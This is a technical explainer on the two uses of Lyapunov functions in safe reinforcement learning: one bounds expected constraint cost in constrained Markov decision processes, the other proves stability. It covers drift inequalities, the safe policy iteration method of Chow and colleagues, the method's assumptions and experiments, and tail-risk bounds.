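# Constraint-satisfaction and stability Lyapunov functions in safe reinforcement learning

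## Two functions that share the name Lyapunov

In reinforcement learning, a program (the agent) learns by trial and error how to act so that it gains reward or avoids cost. In safe reinforcement learning, the agent must also meet a further requirement, often while it is still learning and acts badly. One group of methods enforces this requirement with a Lyapunov function, which assigns a number to every state of a system and satisfies a condition on how that number changes from one step to the next. This is useful because checking the condition on single steps supports a conclusion about the system's whole future.

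Researchers use the name "Lyapunov function" for two different functions. One bounds the average total of an undesirable cost. The other shows that a controlled system stays near a target and converges to it. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (Kushwaha and Biron, 2025) includes both stability and constraint satisfaction in its notion of safety. It also reports that control engineers conventionally use Lyapunov functions to guarantee stability and barrier functions to guarantee constraints. A reader used to that convention will expect a stability theorem from a paper about cost budgets, where the Lyapunov function is instead used to bound the cost.

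### A robot with a budget

A state is a description of the agent and its surroundings that is complete enough to predict the probabilities of what each action leads to. A policy is a rule, possibly random, that picks an action in each state. A Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning, is a process in which the next state depends only on the present state and action, and every step has a cost. Some papers use rewards instead, which are costs with the sign reversed. The expected total cost of a policy is the sum of the costs over a run, averaged over all possible runs according to their probability.

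In *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2018) have a simulated robot cross a 25-by-25 grid. At each step the robot moves to one of the four neighbouring squares, but with probability 0.05 noise sends it to a random neighbour instead. Every move uses one unit of fuel, so shorter routes are better. About three squares in ten hold obstacles, which the robot can drive over but should avoid. Chow and colleagues count steps on obstacles separately from fuel, so the designer doesn't have to decide how many moves one crossing is worth. Each step on an obstacle incurs a constraint cost d of 1, and the total has a limit d₀ of 5.

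This second account turns the task into a constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP: a sequential decision problem with a main objective and a limit on the expected total of a second cost. If x₀ is the starting state and x₁, x₂ and so on are the states that follow, the designer wants the cheapest policy among those that satisfy

E[ d(x₀) + d(x₁) + d(x₂) + … ] ≤ d₀,

where E stands for the expected value. A policy that satisfies the limit is feasible.

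The limit d₀ applies to the average over trips, although Chow and colleagues describe the robot's goal as passing through obstacles at most d₀ times, which sounds like a limit on every trip. A policy that hits no obstacles on nine trips out of ten and drives over fifty on the tenth averages five per trip, so it is feasible when d₀ is 5. A designer who worries about rare bad trips can choose a different constraint cost. Chow and colleagues add one bit to the state to record whether the robot has already entered a hazardous region, and count only the first entry. The expected total cost is then the probability of ever entering the region, and d₀ becomes a limit on that probability.

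Trips on the grid end after at most 200 steps, so the total is always finite. For tasks with no natural end, authors usually multiply each cost by a discount factor γ, a number below 1, once for each step until the cost occurs. *Constrained Variational Policy Optimization for Hybrid Action Spaces* (2026) is a recent example in which a discounted reward is maximised while a discounted cost is kept within a limit, and "feasible" has the same meaning as here. (It uses c for the constraint cost and d for the limit; the letters here follow Chow and colleagues.) Discounting changes what a budget means, because a robot can stay within it while running up costs forever. With γ = 0.99, a robot that drives over an obstacle every 20 steps, starting at step 20, has a discounted total of about 4.5, which is within a budget of 5.

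### A pendulum on its end

Stability is a different concern, and it needs no budget. For example, a motor at the pivot of a rigid pendulum might have the task of holding it upright. The pendulum's state is its angle and angular velocity. Upright and motionless is an equilibrium, meaning a state in which the system remains if it starts exactly there. Without a motor, the slightest nudge topples the pendulum. With a good controller, the pendulum recovers from a nudge and converges to the equilibrium, meaning that its state gets arbitrarily close to upright and motionless and stays that close.

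A stability claim has to name the starting states for which it holds, because a system may not be able to recover from every state. For example, in *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues (2017) study a simulated pendulum whose motor is too weak to stop it from falling once it leans past a certain angle, whatever the policy. Two terms help to specify the starting states. A forward invariant set is a set that the system never leaves once inside. A region of attraction is a forward invariant set from which every trajectory converges to the target. In the MIT course notes *Underactuated Robotics*, Tedrake (2024) reserves "region of attraction" for the largest such set, whereas Berkenkamp and colleagues also apply it to smaller ones.

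Invariance alone is a weaker property than asymptotic stability. A frictionless pendulum swinging about its lowest point never gains energy, so it stays in the set of states with that much energy or less, but it never comes to rest.

In a simple example from Tedrake, a single number x changes at the rate −x + x³, which gives equilibria at −1, 0 and 1. x converges to 0 if it starts strictly between −1 and 1, and diverges if it starts below −1 or above 1. The region of attraction of 0 is therefore the interval between −1 and 1, but checking the system only near 0 would not reveal where that region ends.

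Papers often mention barrier functions alongside Lyapunov functions. A barrier function never increases along the system's path and is positive at every failure state, so a system that starts where the function is negative cannot fail, though it may not converge.

### The two definitions

In the table, x is the current state, x′ is the next state under a given policy, and x₀ is the initial state. A sublevel set is the set of states where a function is at most a given value c. Without discounting, γ is 1.

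| | Cost-bounding Lyapunov function L | Stability Lyapunov function V |
|---|---|---|
| Values | L(x) ≥ 0 in every state; L = 0 once the run has ended | V = 0 at the target; V(x) > 0 in every other state |
| One-step condition | d(x) + γ E[L(x′)] ≤ L(x) in every state before the end | V(x′) < V(x) in every state of a sublevel set except the target |
| What ties it to the claim | L(x₀) ≤ d₀ | The system starts inside that sublevel set |

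L is easiest to understand as money set aside. In each state, the reserve must cover the current charge plus, on average, the reserve needed after the next step. The reserve in the starting state must also fit within the budget. Suppose the robot stands on an obstacle, the next square on its route holds another, the rest of the route is clear, and there is no noise. Then L can be 2 on the first obstacle, 1 on the second and 0 after that. The reserve of 2 covers a charge of 1 plus the next reserve of 1, and the reserve of 1 covers the second charge. On clear ground, where d is 0, an undiscounted L must not rise on average, but it may stay level for the whole run.

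Because the average depends on how the agent acts, an L is always defined with respect to a policy. Chow and colleagues begin with a baseline policy already known to be feasible. Its expected remaining constraint cost, as a function of the state, is a valid L. They then enlarge this function, within the budget, so that other policies that perform better on the main objective can satisfy the same inequality.

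V is more like height in a bowl whose lowest point is the target. Each step must take the system lower until it arrives. In Tedrake's example, V = x²/2 works because it changes at the rate −x² + x⁴, which is negative for every x between −1 and 1 except 0. Time is continuous here, so a negative rate of change replaces the drop from V(x) to V(x′). The definition of V includes no constraint cost or budget. Only the order of V's values matters, so half of V would prove the same thing. Half of a valid L may fail because it may be too small to cover the constraint costs.

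### From differential equations to cost budgets

The stability function is much older than the constraint-satisfaction function. In 1892 the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov proposed a way to prove that a system of differential equations is stable without solving the equations. The method is to find a function of the state that is positive away from the equilibrium and decreases along every trajectory. Energy is the model for such a function. Tedrake uses the example of a hanging pendulum with friction. Its angle over time has no practical closed formula, but its energy changes at a rate of −b times the square of its angular velocity, where b is the strength of the friction. That rate is never positive, but it is zero for an instant at the top of each swing, so proving that the pendulum comes to rest takes one further argument.

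Control engineers adopted the method in the twentieth century, and Rudolf Kalman and John Bertram surveyed it in 1960 for discrete-time as well as continuous-time systems. They noted that a system can usually descend on a given function in more than one way, which leaves some freedom to optimise something else. Perkins, Engelbrecht and Barto (2000), in *Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, let a learning agent use that freedom. They point out that the basic Lyapunov method brings a system to its target but does not explicitly account for the cost of getting there. Their design uses the Lyapunov function to bring the system to its target and the learning algorithm to manage the cost.

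Perkins and Barto (2002), in *Lyapunov Design for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, turned the idea into a general method. The designer supplies a few ready-made controllers, each of which lowers the function, and the agent learns when to switch among them. The target may be a region instead of a point, and in the deterministic case every step must lower the function by at least a fixed amount. Because every available choice lowers the function, the guarantee holds however the agent chooses, even at random. They tested this on a pendulum whose motor is too weak to swing it upright without first rocking it back and forth. In the first ten test trials of each run, the restricted agent always succeeded, while the agent with the least built-in knowledge succeeded about half the time. But the restriction slowed the agent, which after long training needed 21.0 seconds on average, compared with 18.7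 for the other agent.

Perkins and Barto assumed that the designer knows the system's dynamics. Berkenkamp and colleagues relaxed that assumption in 2017. Their algorithm starts with a rough model and a policy that works in a small region of attraction. It collects measurements only where the system can still recover, and uses them to improve the policy and enlarge the region. They still use the function V and define safety in terms of stability, so failure means leaving the region of attraction. In their simulation, the pendulum never fell during learning.

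Chow and colleagues introduced the function L in 2018, when they carried the name Lyapunov over to CMDPs. They write that earlier work in reinforcement learning had used Lyapunov functions to guarantee stability, or a return to a region of attraction, but that nobody had used them to model the constraints of a CMDP. They also credit Perkins and Barto with the first study of Lyapunov functions in reinforcement learning, which is a little generous, since Perkins and Barto themselves describe similar work from 1994 by Singh and colleagues on robots that avoid collisions. The claim about CMDPs fits the papers of 2002 and 2017. In both, the agent minimises costs, but neither paper sets a budget on the expected total of a second cost.

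The older use continues alongside the newer one. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (2026), for example, presents a method that trains a neural controller together with V and then certifies a region of attraction. Readers therefore cannot tell which function a paper uses from its date or from the word "safe" in its title.

The difference matters to anyone who relies on the result. A robot can stay within its constraint budget by moving back and forth over clear ground, far from any obstacle, until its 200 steps run out, without ever reaching its destination. A pendulum can return upright from every start in its region of attraction and still put any amount of wear on its motor along the way. A reader told only that a learned controller is "safe, by a Lyapunov argument" can't tell whether it stays within a budget or returns to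 an equilibrium.

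## How to tell from the formulas which function a paper uses

The one-step condition on a Lyapunov function usually shows which kind a paper uses. The conditions for the two kinds look alike at first because both are special cases of one older inequality, which also explains why either kind of function can prove something about a whole run.

### The inequality behind both

Let V, f and g be any three nonnegative functions of the state, and suppose that in every state x

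E[V(x′)] ≤ V(x) − f(x) + g(x).

This is a drift inequality, meaning a condition on how much a function of the state changes, on average, in one step. V has to fall by f on average, except that g allows it to fall by less, or to rise. For a run that starts in x₀ and stops at time τ, it follows that

E[ sum of f(xₜ) over t < τ ] ≤ V(x₀) + E[ sum of g(xₜ) over t < τ ].

The time τ may be random, but it must be a stopping time, which means that someone who has watched the run so far can always tell whether τ has arrived. The robot's first contact with an obstacle is a stopping time, but its last contact isn't, because that depends on what the robot does later.

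In the money reserve example, V is the balance, f is spending and g is income. If the balance never goes below zero, total spending can't exceed the opening balance plus total income. The drift inequality gives the same result for averages.

The proof consists of adding up the steps. Averaged over all the states that the system may be in at time t, the drift inequality becomes

E[V(xₜ₊₁)] ≤ E[V(xₜ)] − E[f(xₜ)] + E[g(xₜ)].

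Write this line for t = 0, 1, and so on up to n − 1, and add the n lines. Every intermediate value of V occurs once on each side and cancels. (If one of the g terms is infinite, the bound is infinite and there is nothing to prove.) What remains is

E[V(xₙ)] + E[ sum of f(xₜ) over t < n ] ≤ V(x₀) + E[ sum of g(xₜ) over t < n ].

Since V(xₙ) is at least zero, we can drop it, and this proves the claim for a fixed number of steps.

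A random τ needs a little more care, and lecture notes from the University of Illinois (2006) cover it in less than a page. V(xₙ) plus all the f terms so far minus all the g terms so far is a supermartingale, a random sequence whose expected next value is never above its present value. The notes stop this sequence at τ, at step N, or at the first step where f + g reaches N, whichever comes first. The sums stay bounded up to that moment, so the expected value on stopping is at most V(x₀). Letting N grow gives the bound for τ itself, because sums of nonnegative terms can only increase towards their limits.

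The proof fails if V can be negative. Consider a system that moves from 0 to 1 to 2 and so on, incurring a cost of 1 at every step. The function V(n) = −n starts at 0 and satisfies the drift inequality with f = 1 and g = 0, yet the total cost is infinite. A reader should therefore first check that the function is nonnegative at every state the system can visit.

*Markov Models* (2007), an appendix to Sean Meyn's textbook on the control of networks, calls this result the Comparison Theorem. The appendix condenses a 1993 monograph by Meyn and Richard Tweedie, which has a theorem of the same name.

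### Two choices of f and g

For the cost-bounding function, f is the constraint cost d, g is zero everywhere, and τ is the end of the run. The theorem then bounds the expected total constraint cost by L(x₀), and the requirement L(x₀) ≤ d₀ keeps that total within the budget d₀. Chow and colleagues reach the same bound by applying the one-step condition repeatedly. The only change for a discounted problem is to sum the steps for γᵗL(xₜ) instead of L(xₜ). Each constraint cost is then multiplied by γᵗ, so the sum is the discounted total.

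For stability, f is positive outside a target set S, and g is zero outside S. The simplest case, known in probability theory as Foster's criterion, has f = 1 everywhere and g equal to a constant b on S. If the system starts outside S, g is zero at every step before it reaches S, and the sum of f over those steps is the number of steps. So the expected time to reach S is at most V(x₀).

For example, suppose a queue gains a customer with probability 0.4 at each step and otherwise loses one, or stays empty if it is already empty. Let V = 5n, where n is the number of customers waiting. While the queue isn't empty, V falls by exactly 1 on average, so the queue takes at most 5n steps on average to empty. From the empty state, V rises by 2 on average, which the criterion permits with b = 3.

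The queue fills up again, but Foster's criterion establishes recurrence, meaning that the system keeps coming back. According to *Markov Models*, if the system can reach some fixed state from every other state, a suitable V exists exactly when the system is positive recurrent, which means that the average time between returns is finite. In *Stability of Markovian Processes I*, Meyn and Tweedie (1992) acknowledge that "stability" usually means that paths converge to a fixed point, whereas they apply it to a range of weaker behaviours in random systems. Their drift condition has no g and requires a fall in the function only outside the set.

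The upright pendulum's V is a special case without noise, where f(x) is the drop V(x) − V(x′), which is positive everywhere except at the target. If every step outside the target lowers V by at least some fixed δ > 0, as in the designs of Perkins and Barto, the system reaches the target in at most V(x₀)/δ steps. Without such a δ, the drops can become arbitrarily small, and proving convergence requires further assumptions.

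### One inequality, two research aims

Because the algebra is shared, authors have had to explain what they use it for. In the literature review of *Bounding Stationary Expectations of Markov Processes*, Glynn and Zeevi (2008) write that Meyn and Tweedie's 1993 monograph mainly uses drift conditions to establish stability and recurrence, while their own aim is to derive computable bounds on expectations from such conditions. They also note that Meyn and Tweedie call the function in the inequality a Lyapunov function.

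Glynn and Zeevi mostly study systems that run forever, where the undiscounted total cost is usually infinite and the average cost per step is more useful. They set g to a constant c in every state. By the theorem, the expected total of f after n steps is then at most V(x₀) + cn. The average per step is therefore at most V(x₀)/n + c, which approaches c as n grows.

For the queue, the choice of function depends on the aim. To bound the average length, we set f to the number of customers n and V to 2.5n². On average, V changes by −n + 2.5 when the queue isn't empty and rises by 1 when it is. So c = 2.5 works in every state, and the long-run average length is at most 2.5 (the exact value is 2). The value of c matters here because it is the bound we want. In Foster's criterion, the constant b only has to be finite, so a proof of recurrence would still hold with a much larger b.

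This difference helps identify a paper's purpose, but one author can have both purposes. In *Stability, Performance Evaluation, and Optimization*, Meyn uses Lyapunov functions to verify stability and to bound performance.

### Older Lyapunov functions in decision-process theory

The cost-bounding inequality itself is much older than its use by Chow and colleagues. Hordijk (1977), in *Dynamic Programming and Markov Potential Theory*, a monograph first printed in 1974, proves that if a nonnegative cost c and a nonnegative function v satisfy

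c(x) + E[v(x′)] ≤ v(x)

in every state, then the expected total of c is at most v. With d in place of c and L in place of v, this is the undiscounted condition on L. Hordijk calls v "superharmonic", a term from potential theory, and the theorem has no budget.

Hordijk next derives a stability test from the cost bound by setting the cost of every step to 1 and ending the count when the system returns to a fixed state. The cost bound then limits the expected return time, so the system is positive recurrent if it can get from any state to any other. Hordijk labels this result the "Foster criterion – Liapunov function criterion", but doesn't attach Lyapunov's name to the cost bound itself. A later chapter counts cost and elapsed time together, so that one function bounds both until the system returns.

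The name also reached constrained decision processes before 2018. Altman (1998), in *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria*, studies CMDPs with what he calls uniform Lyapunov functions. This seems to conflict with the statement by Chow and colleagues that nobody had used Lyapunov functions to model the constraints of a CMDP. But the definition of a uniform Lyapunov function probably removes the conflict. Piunovskiy and Zhang, in *On the continuity of the projection mapping from strategic measures to occupation measures*, define it as a function μ, at least 1 everywhere, for which

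1 + E[μ(x′), counted as 0 if the run has ended] ≤ μ(x)

in every state and for every action, along with two technical conditions. The charge is 1 per step, whatever the constraint cost may be. So μ bounds the expected length of a run under every policy, and it includes neither d nor d₀. If Altman uses the term in the same sense, the function ensures that runs end soon enough for totals to make sense, and the constraint enters separately. The contents list of Altman's book on CMDPs, available from Schweitzer Online, points the same way: uniform Lyapunov functions appear in a chapter that classifies decision processes, next to a section on processes that eventually end.

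A search for "Lyapunov" and "constrained Markov decision process" can therefore turn up a function that bounds time rather than constraint cost.

### Five checks, in order

The first check decides most cases, and the others help when the notation is unfamiliar or the paper mixes several conditions.

1. By how much must the function fall at each step, and can that amount be zero away from the target? If the amount is a constraint cost that is zero in harmless states, the function bounds cost. If it is positive everywhere outside a target, the function is a candidate for proving stability or recurrence. Finding the amount can take some work, because notation varies. Many probabilists write PV for the expected next value of V, so they state the condition as PV ≤ V − f + g. *Markov Models* puts the expected change on the left, as in DV ≤ −f + g. Chow and colleagues write T[L] ≤ L, with the policy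 and d as subscripts on T. That looks as if L need only not rise, but T adds d to the expected next value, so the amount is d.

2. Where must the function be zero? A stability function for a single equilibrium is zero only there, whereas L may be zero in many states besides the end of the run. Wherever L is zero, the inequality leaves no room for a charge now or for a positive L after the next step. The zeros of L therefore mark states from which the policy never incurs any constraint cost again. This check is less reliable for random systems, since a function that satisfies Foster's criterion need not be zero anywhere.

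3. Does the paper compare the starting value with a budget? L(x₀) ≤ d₀ has a lookalike in stability proofs, V(x₀) ≤ c, which places the start inside a sublevel set. The way to tell them apart is to ask where the number on the right comes from. The designer fixes d₀ in units of constraint cost before anyone looks for L. The level c depends on the choice of V. If the start is random, the average of L(x₀) has to fit the budget, and this average can be infinite even though L is finite in every state. Piunovskiy and Zhang give an example for μ. From state x, a run ends with probability 1/2ˣ at each step and otherwise stays where it is, so it lasts 2ˣ steps on average. If the starting state is x with probability 0.4 × 0.6ˣ⁻¹, the terms of the average grow by a factor of 1.2 from each x to the next, and the sum is infinite.

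4. Is there a discount factor on the next value? In d(x) + γE[L(x′)] ≤ L(x), the factor γ makes the condition easier to satisfy, and L can then rise even on average. Suppose that a robot's fixed route has a single obstacle ten steps ahead, and γ is 0.9. The expected discounted cost is about 0.35 at the start and grows at every step until it reaches 1 on the obstacle. A factor on the present value works the other way: E[V(x′)] ≤ 0.9V(x) forces V to fall by a tenth on average, and stability proofs often use conditions of this form. The letter γ is not a safe guide either. In *Markov Models* it stands for a discount rate, so γ = 0.01 there corresponds to a factor of about 0.99 here.

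5. Does the condition hold on average, or for every state that may come next? Chow and colleagues average over the policy's random actions and over the random results of those actions. If a paper demands a fall for every possible next state, it is almost certainly about stability. An average proves little by itself, because Foster's criterion and the conditions of Meyn and Tweedie are averages as well. It does tell the reader that the function may go up on some individual steps.

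### A small example

Suppose a run starts in state A. From A it moves to state B or ends, with probability 1/2 each, and from B it always ends. Only B has a constraint cost, which is 1. We set L to the expected total cost from each state, so L(B) = 1, L(A) = 0.5 and L = 0 at the end.

Both one-step conditions hold with equality. In A, the charge is 0 and the expected next value is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5. In B, the charge is 1 and the next value is 0. If the budget is 0.5, the starting value equals it, so L proves that the policy is feasible.

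Yet whenever the system moves from A to B, L doubles. Half of all runs do this, and each has a total cost of 1, twice the budget. This is allowed because the budget limits the average over runs. But L can't serve as a stability function with the end of the run as its target. It fails the first check because the required decrease at A is zero, even though A isn't the target. It fails the fifth because one of the two possible next states has a higher value. With a discount factor of 0.9, L(A) would be 0.45 while the expected next value stayed at 0.5, so L would rise on average too.

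One stability function V for the same system is 2 in A, 1 in B and 0 at the end. V falls by at least 1 on every possible step, which proves that every run ends within two steps. The proof doesn't depend on the constraint cost. If the constraint cost in B were 1,000 instead of 1, the same V would still be valid, but L(A) would have to be at least 500.

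## What a cost-bounding Lyapunov function proves

A cost-bounding Lyapunov function L proves that a policy's expected total constraint cost is at most L(x₀). From one feasible policy, Chow and colleagues construct an L that gives this bound for a whole set of policies, then search that set for a policy that does better on the main objective. A bound for the original policy alone would be of little use, because a designer who can compute L for that policy already knows its cost.

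### From one feasible policy to many

The construction starts with a feasible baseline policy B. Write E_B for an average taken when B picks the actions. For B, the one-step condition on L is

d(x) + E_B[L(x′)] ≤ L(x)

in every state before the end, and B's own expected remaining constraint cost meets it with equality.

Now keep L fixed and replace B with another policy π. If

d(x) + E_π[L(x′)] ≤ L(x)

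in every state before the end, then π is feasible too. The proof is the same summation as for the drift inequality, and it works wherever L came from. Mhamed and Gu (2023), in *SCPO*, write it out as an induction.

The condition on π applies to each state separately, but the budget limits the total cost over a whole trajectory. Suppose a robot's route has two forks, and at each it can take a detour over clear ground or a shortcut over three obstacles. Each obstacle adds 1 to the cost, the budget is 5, and there is no noise. A policy that takes only one of the shortcuts has a cost of 3 and is feasible, but a policy that takes both has a cost of 6 and is not. Knowing that some feasible policy takes the shortcut at a fork is therefore not enough to decide whether the robot should take it.

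With a suitable L, the robot can decide at each fork separately. Suppose the baseline takes both detours, at zero cost, and L is 5 at the first fork and 2 at the second. L is 5, 4 and 3 on the obstacles of the first shortcut, and 3, 2 and 1 on those of the second. On each detour, L equals its value at the detour's far end. At the first fork, the condition allows the shortcut because L is 5 both at the fork and on the shortcut's first square. At the second fork, L is 3 on the shortcut's first square and 0 on the detour, so the condition allows the shortcut with probability at most 2/3. Within these limits, the robot's expected cost is at most 3 from the first shortcut plus 2 from the second, or 5 in total.

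For a fixed L, the condition is also linear in the action probabilities. Finding the best probabilities for one state is therefore a small linear program, a problem with a linear objective and linear constraints that standard methods solve quickly.

### Spending the rest of the budget

If L is simply B's own expected cost, no new policy may cost more than B from any state. In the example, that L is zero at both forks, so it rules out both shortcuts although the whole budget is unspent. Chow and colleagues therefore add an auxiliary cost ε(x) ≥ 0 to the constraint cost in each state, and let L be the expected remaining total of d + ε under the baseline. The condition on π then simplifies to

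E_π[L(x′)] ≤ E_B[L(x′)] + ε(x).

So ε(x) is how much π may raise the expected next value of L above what the baseline would produce. The L in the example comes from an ε of 3 at the first fork, 2 at the second and 0 elsewhere.

The expected total of ε over a baseline run must fit into the unused part of the budget. Chow and colleagues choose ε with a linear program that maximises the sum of ε over all states under this limit, reasoning that a larger ε admits more policies. The solution puts everything into the state that the baseline visits least. For example, if 2 units of budget are unused and the baseline enters some square 0.01 times per run on average, fewer than any other, then ε is 200 in that square and zero in all others. This maximises the sum, but in every other state the new policy may not raise the expected next value of L at all. (If the baseline never visits some state, the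 maximum is infinite.)

A more even solution makes ε the same in every state:

ε = (d₀ − baseline's expected cost) / baseline's expected duration.

With a budget of 5, a baseline cost of 3 and an expected duration of 40 steps, ε is 2/40 = 0.05 per step, and L starts at 3 + 40 × 0.05 = 5. If a shortcut from some square leads to a state where L is 0.5 higher than after the baseline's move, the new policy may take the shortcut with probability 0.1. When the expected duration is hard to compute, Chow and colleagues suggest dividing by the maximum duration instead. This is safe but wastes part of the budget. If runs can last up to 200 steps, ε falls to 0.01, L starts at 3.4, and the new policy cannot use the remaining 1.6 units.

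### When the best policy is in the set

Which policies are in the set depends on how the designer distributes ε. Suppose the first shortcut saves 10 moves and the second saves 20. The best feasible policy always takes the second and takes the first with probability 2/3, which saves 26.7 moves on average. The set contains this policy if ε is 2 at the first shortcut and 3 at the second. If those values are swapped, the robot can take the second shortcut with probability at most 2/3, and it saves at most 23.3 moves on average.

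Chow and colleagues prove that some ε always turns L into the optimal policy's own expected cost. But their formula for this ε contains the optimal policy, which is what the designer is looking for. This ε can also be negative in states where the optimal policy is more careful than the baseline, and L then violates the baseline's inequality there. They replace it with an upper bound, which they call ε*:

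ε*(x) = 2 × (maximum duration) × (largest possible d) × (distance between the two policies in x).

The distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two policies' action probabilities, so it is 0 if those probabilities are the same and 1 if the policies never choose the same action.

With ε*, the set contains an optimal policy if the baseline is close enough to it. One part of this closeness assumption keeps L(x₀) within the budget, and it requires that in every state

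distance ≤ (d₀ − baseline's expected cost) / (2 × (maximum duration)² × (largest possible d)).

This requirement is very strict. In the grid world, where d₀ is 5, runs last up to 200 steps and d is at most 1, the distance can be at most 5/80,000, or about 0.00006, even for a baseline that never touches an obstacle. Two deterministic policies that differ in a single square have distance 1 there. If some policy could incur the largest d at every step of a run of maximum length, another part of the assumption is impossible to meet unless the baseline is already optimal. The assumption is sufficient but not necessary, since in the shortcut example a good ε exists even though the two policies are far apart. Even so, the optimality theorem is a poor guide to what the algorithm achieves on a typical task. Chow and colleagues write that the assumption is hard to verify and that their practical algorithms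 have no optimality guarantee.

### Safe policy iteration

Their main algorithm, safe policy iteration, repeats the construction. Each round has four steps:

1. Compute the current policy's expected constraint cost, choose ε, and compute L.
2. Compute the current policy's expected main cost from every state.
3. In each state, choose the action probabilities that give the lowest expected main cost, judged by step 2, among those that satisfy the condition on L.
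4. Make the result the new baseline.

If the first policy is feasible, every later one is as well. The current policy always satisfies its own condition, so step 3 always has a solution. Any policy it produces has an expected constraint cost of at most L(x₀) ≤ d₀. The expected main cost also never rises, because keeping the current action probabilities is always an option. To make the policies themselves converge, Chow and colleagues add small strictly curved terms to the two optimisation problems so that each has a single solution.

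The algorithm can stop short of the best policy. Suppose it reaches the policy that always takes the first shortcut and takes the second with probability 2/3. This policy's expected cost is 5, which uses the whole budget, so a constant ε must be 0. L is then the policy's own expected cost, which is 2 at the second fork, so no update can raise the probability of the second shortcut above 2/3. The better policy would take the first shortcut less often and the second more often, but the condition forbids any increase in expected cost at the second fork, even one offset by a decrease at the first.

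A companion algorithm, safe value iteration, updates an estimate of the main cost one step at a time instead of fully evaluating each policy. It has the same feasibility property.

### What the designer must already have

The first premise is that a feasible baseline policy is available. Chow and colleagues suggest using the policy that minimises the expected constraint cost and ignores the main objective. If that policy exceeds the budget, no feasible policy exists. Finding the cost-minimising policy is an ordinary Markov decision problem if the model is known. Otherwise, the agent has to learn the policy and may act unsafely while learning. Mhamed and Gu consider the need for a baseline a serious limitation, since a designer without a feasible policy must first find one with another optimiser.

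The proofs also assume a finite set of states and exact knowledge of the transition probabilities. They use both assumptions at every step, because the condition contains the expected next value of L. An agent that estimates its costs from trial runs can expect approximate feasibility at best. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, derive such a guarantee for a method without a Lyapunov function. If the first policy is feasible, then with high probability no later policy exceeds the limit by more than a certain margin. The margin shrinks as the agent makes more runs per update, but bias in the estimates keeps it above some minimum, and the guaranteed probability falls in proportion to the number of updates. A designer can compensate by subtracting the margin from the limit in advance. Further errors arise when neural networks replace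 the exact functions, and also in continuous control, to which Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2019) extended the method in *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control*.

Finally, Chow and colleagues assume that every run ends within a fixed number of steps under every policy, because time-outs are common in reinforcement learning. L does not prove this, since even a robot that never arrives can satisfy the condition. The cost bound holds without termination because the summation works for any number of steps, but the construction of L requires it. A constant ε is the unused budget divided by the expected duration, so if the duration is infinite, ε is zero and no step gets any of the unused budget. Chow and colleagues note that the assumption can be relaxed with a discount factor.

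Even when all the premises hold, feasibility at every update does not limit the total constraint cost of learning. Each run has an expected constraint cost of at most 5, so the expected total over a thousand runs can reach 5,000.

### The grid-world experiments

Chow and colleagues tested the method on the grid described earlier, which has 625 states, noise of 0.05 and a limit of 200 steps per run. The robot starts in one corner and receives a reward of 1,000 for reaching a destination placed at random along the opposite side. Each result is an average over 20 trials.

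In the planning experiments, the algorithms were given the transition probabilities, so the premises held. They all started from the policy that minimises the constraint cost, and the share of squares with obstacles varied from none to half. Two of the competing methods replaced the budget with a conservative constraint. One limits the expected constraint cost at the next step, in every state, to d₀ divided by the maximum duration, which is 0.025 for a budget of 5 and 200 steps. A robot with obstacles on three sides exceeds this limit through noise alone if the noise picks all four neighbours equally often.

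| Method | Constraint | Main objective |
|---|---|---|
| Safe policy iteration | Satisfied at every obstacle density | Good throughout |
| Safe value iteration | Satisfied at every obstacle density | Near-optimal with few obstacles, worse with many |
| Conservative substitutes | Satisfied | Hardly better than the starting policy |
| Lagrangian method (adds the constraint cost, times a weight, to the main cost) | Violated as obstacles became denser | Near-optimal in most settings |

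Chow and colleagues attribute the weaknesses of safe value iteration and the Lagrangian method to numerical problems. A single linear program over all states and actions finds the exact optimum, so their method's advantage in planning is speed. On a larger, 60-by-60 grid, the linear program took over 9,500 seconds. Safe policy iteration and safe value iteration each took 25 seconds per round. Safe policy iteration needed about 60 rounds, or 1,500 seconds, and safe value iteration needed about 200, or 5,000 seconds.

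In the learning experiments, the agent didn't know the transition probabilities. It observed either its position or an image of the whole map, and the budget was 1 or 5. Neural networks estimated the costs and the expected duration, and the agent used these estimates to compute a constant ε. Chow and colleagues adapted deep Q-learning, which learns the value of each action, and an approximate form of policy iteration in this way. The safe versions learned to solve the task, in some cases about as well as the unconstrained originals. The Lagrangian method often earned less reward and violated the constraint more often during training, even though its weight came from an extensive search.

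Every algorithm started from a randomised baseline to make the learning tasks harder. Such a policy is not guaranteed to be feasible, so these runs did not meet the theorem's first premise. The reported result therefore covers only the time after the algorithm had found its first safe policy. In these runs, all later policies stayed safe.

### An average over runs

The graphs from these experiments show average constraint costs, which are also what the theorem limits. In *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) measured how far the costs of trained policies' worst runs exceed the average. They tested five standard algorithms that constrain the expected cost per run, none of them based on Lyapunov functions. In one simulated navigation task with a budget of 25, only one of the five kept its average cost within the budget, at 19, and it did worst at the task itself.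 Despite this caution, the worst tenth of its runs cost 139 on average.

L does limit single runs indirectly. By Markov's inequality, a nonnegative random quantity with average m reaches a value a with probability at most m/a. Applied to the total constraint cost, this gives

P(total cost ≥ a) ≤ L(x₀)/a ≤ d₀/a.

With a budget of 5, at most one run in twenty can cost 100 or more. This bound can't be improved, because a policy that costs 100 in one run out of twenty and nothing in the others averages exactly 5. At a = 5, however, the bound is 1, so it gives no information. A policy that costs 5.05 in 99% of its runs and nothing in the rest averages just under 5, so it is feasible even though it exceeds the budget in 99% of its runs.

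Ville's inequality, published in 1939, extends Markov's bound from one moment to the whole run. It applies to nonnegative supermartingales. Without discounting, L(xₜ) is one, since it can't rise on average. Ville's inequality then gives

P(L(xₜ) ≥ λ at some time t) ≤ L(x₀)/λ.

*SCARCE* (2026) proves the inequality by stopping the process, here L, when it first reaches the threshold λ, or after N steps if that comes sooner. The average value of L at the stopping time is at most L(x₀). L is at least λ in the runs that reached λ and at least zero in the others, so λ times the probability of reaching λ within N steps is at most L(x₀). Letting N go to infinity completes the proof.

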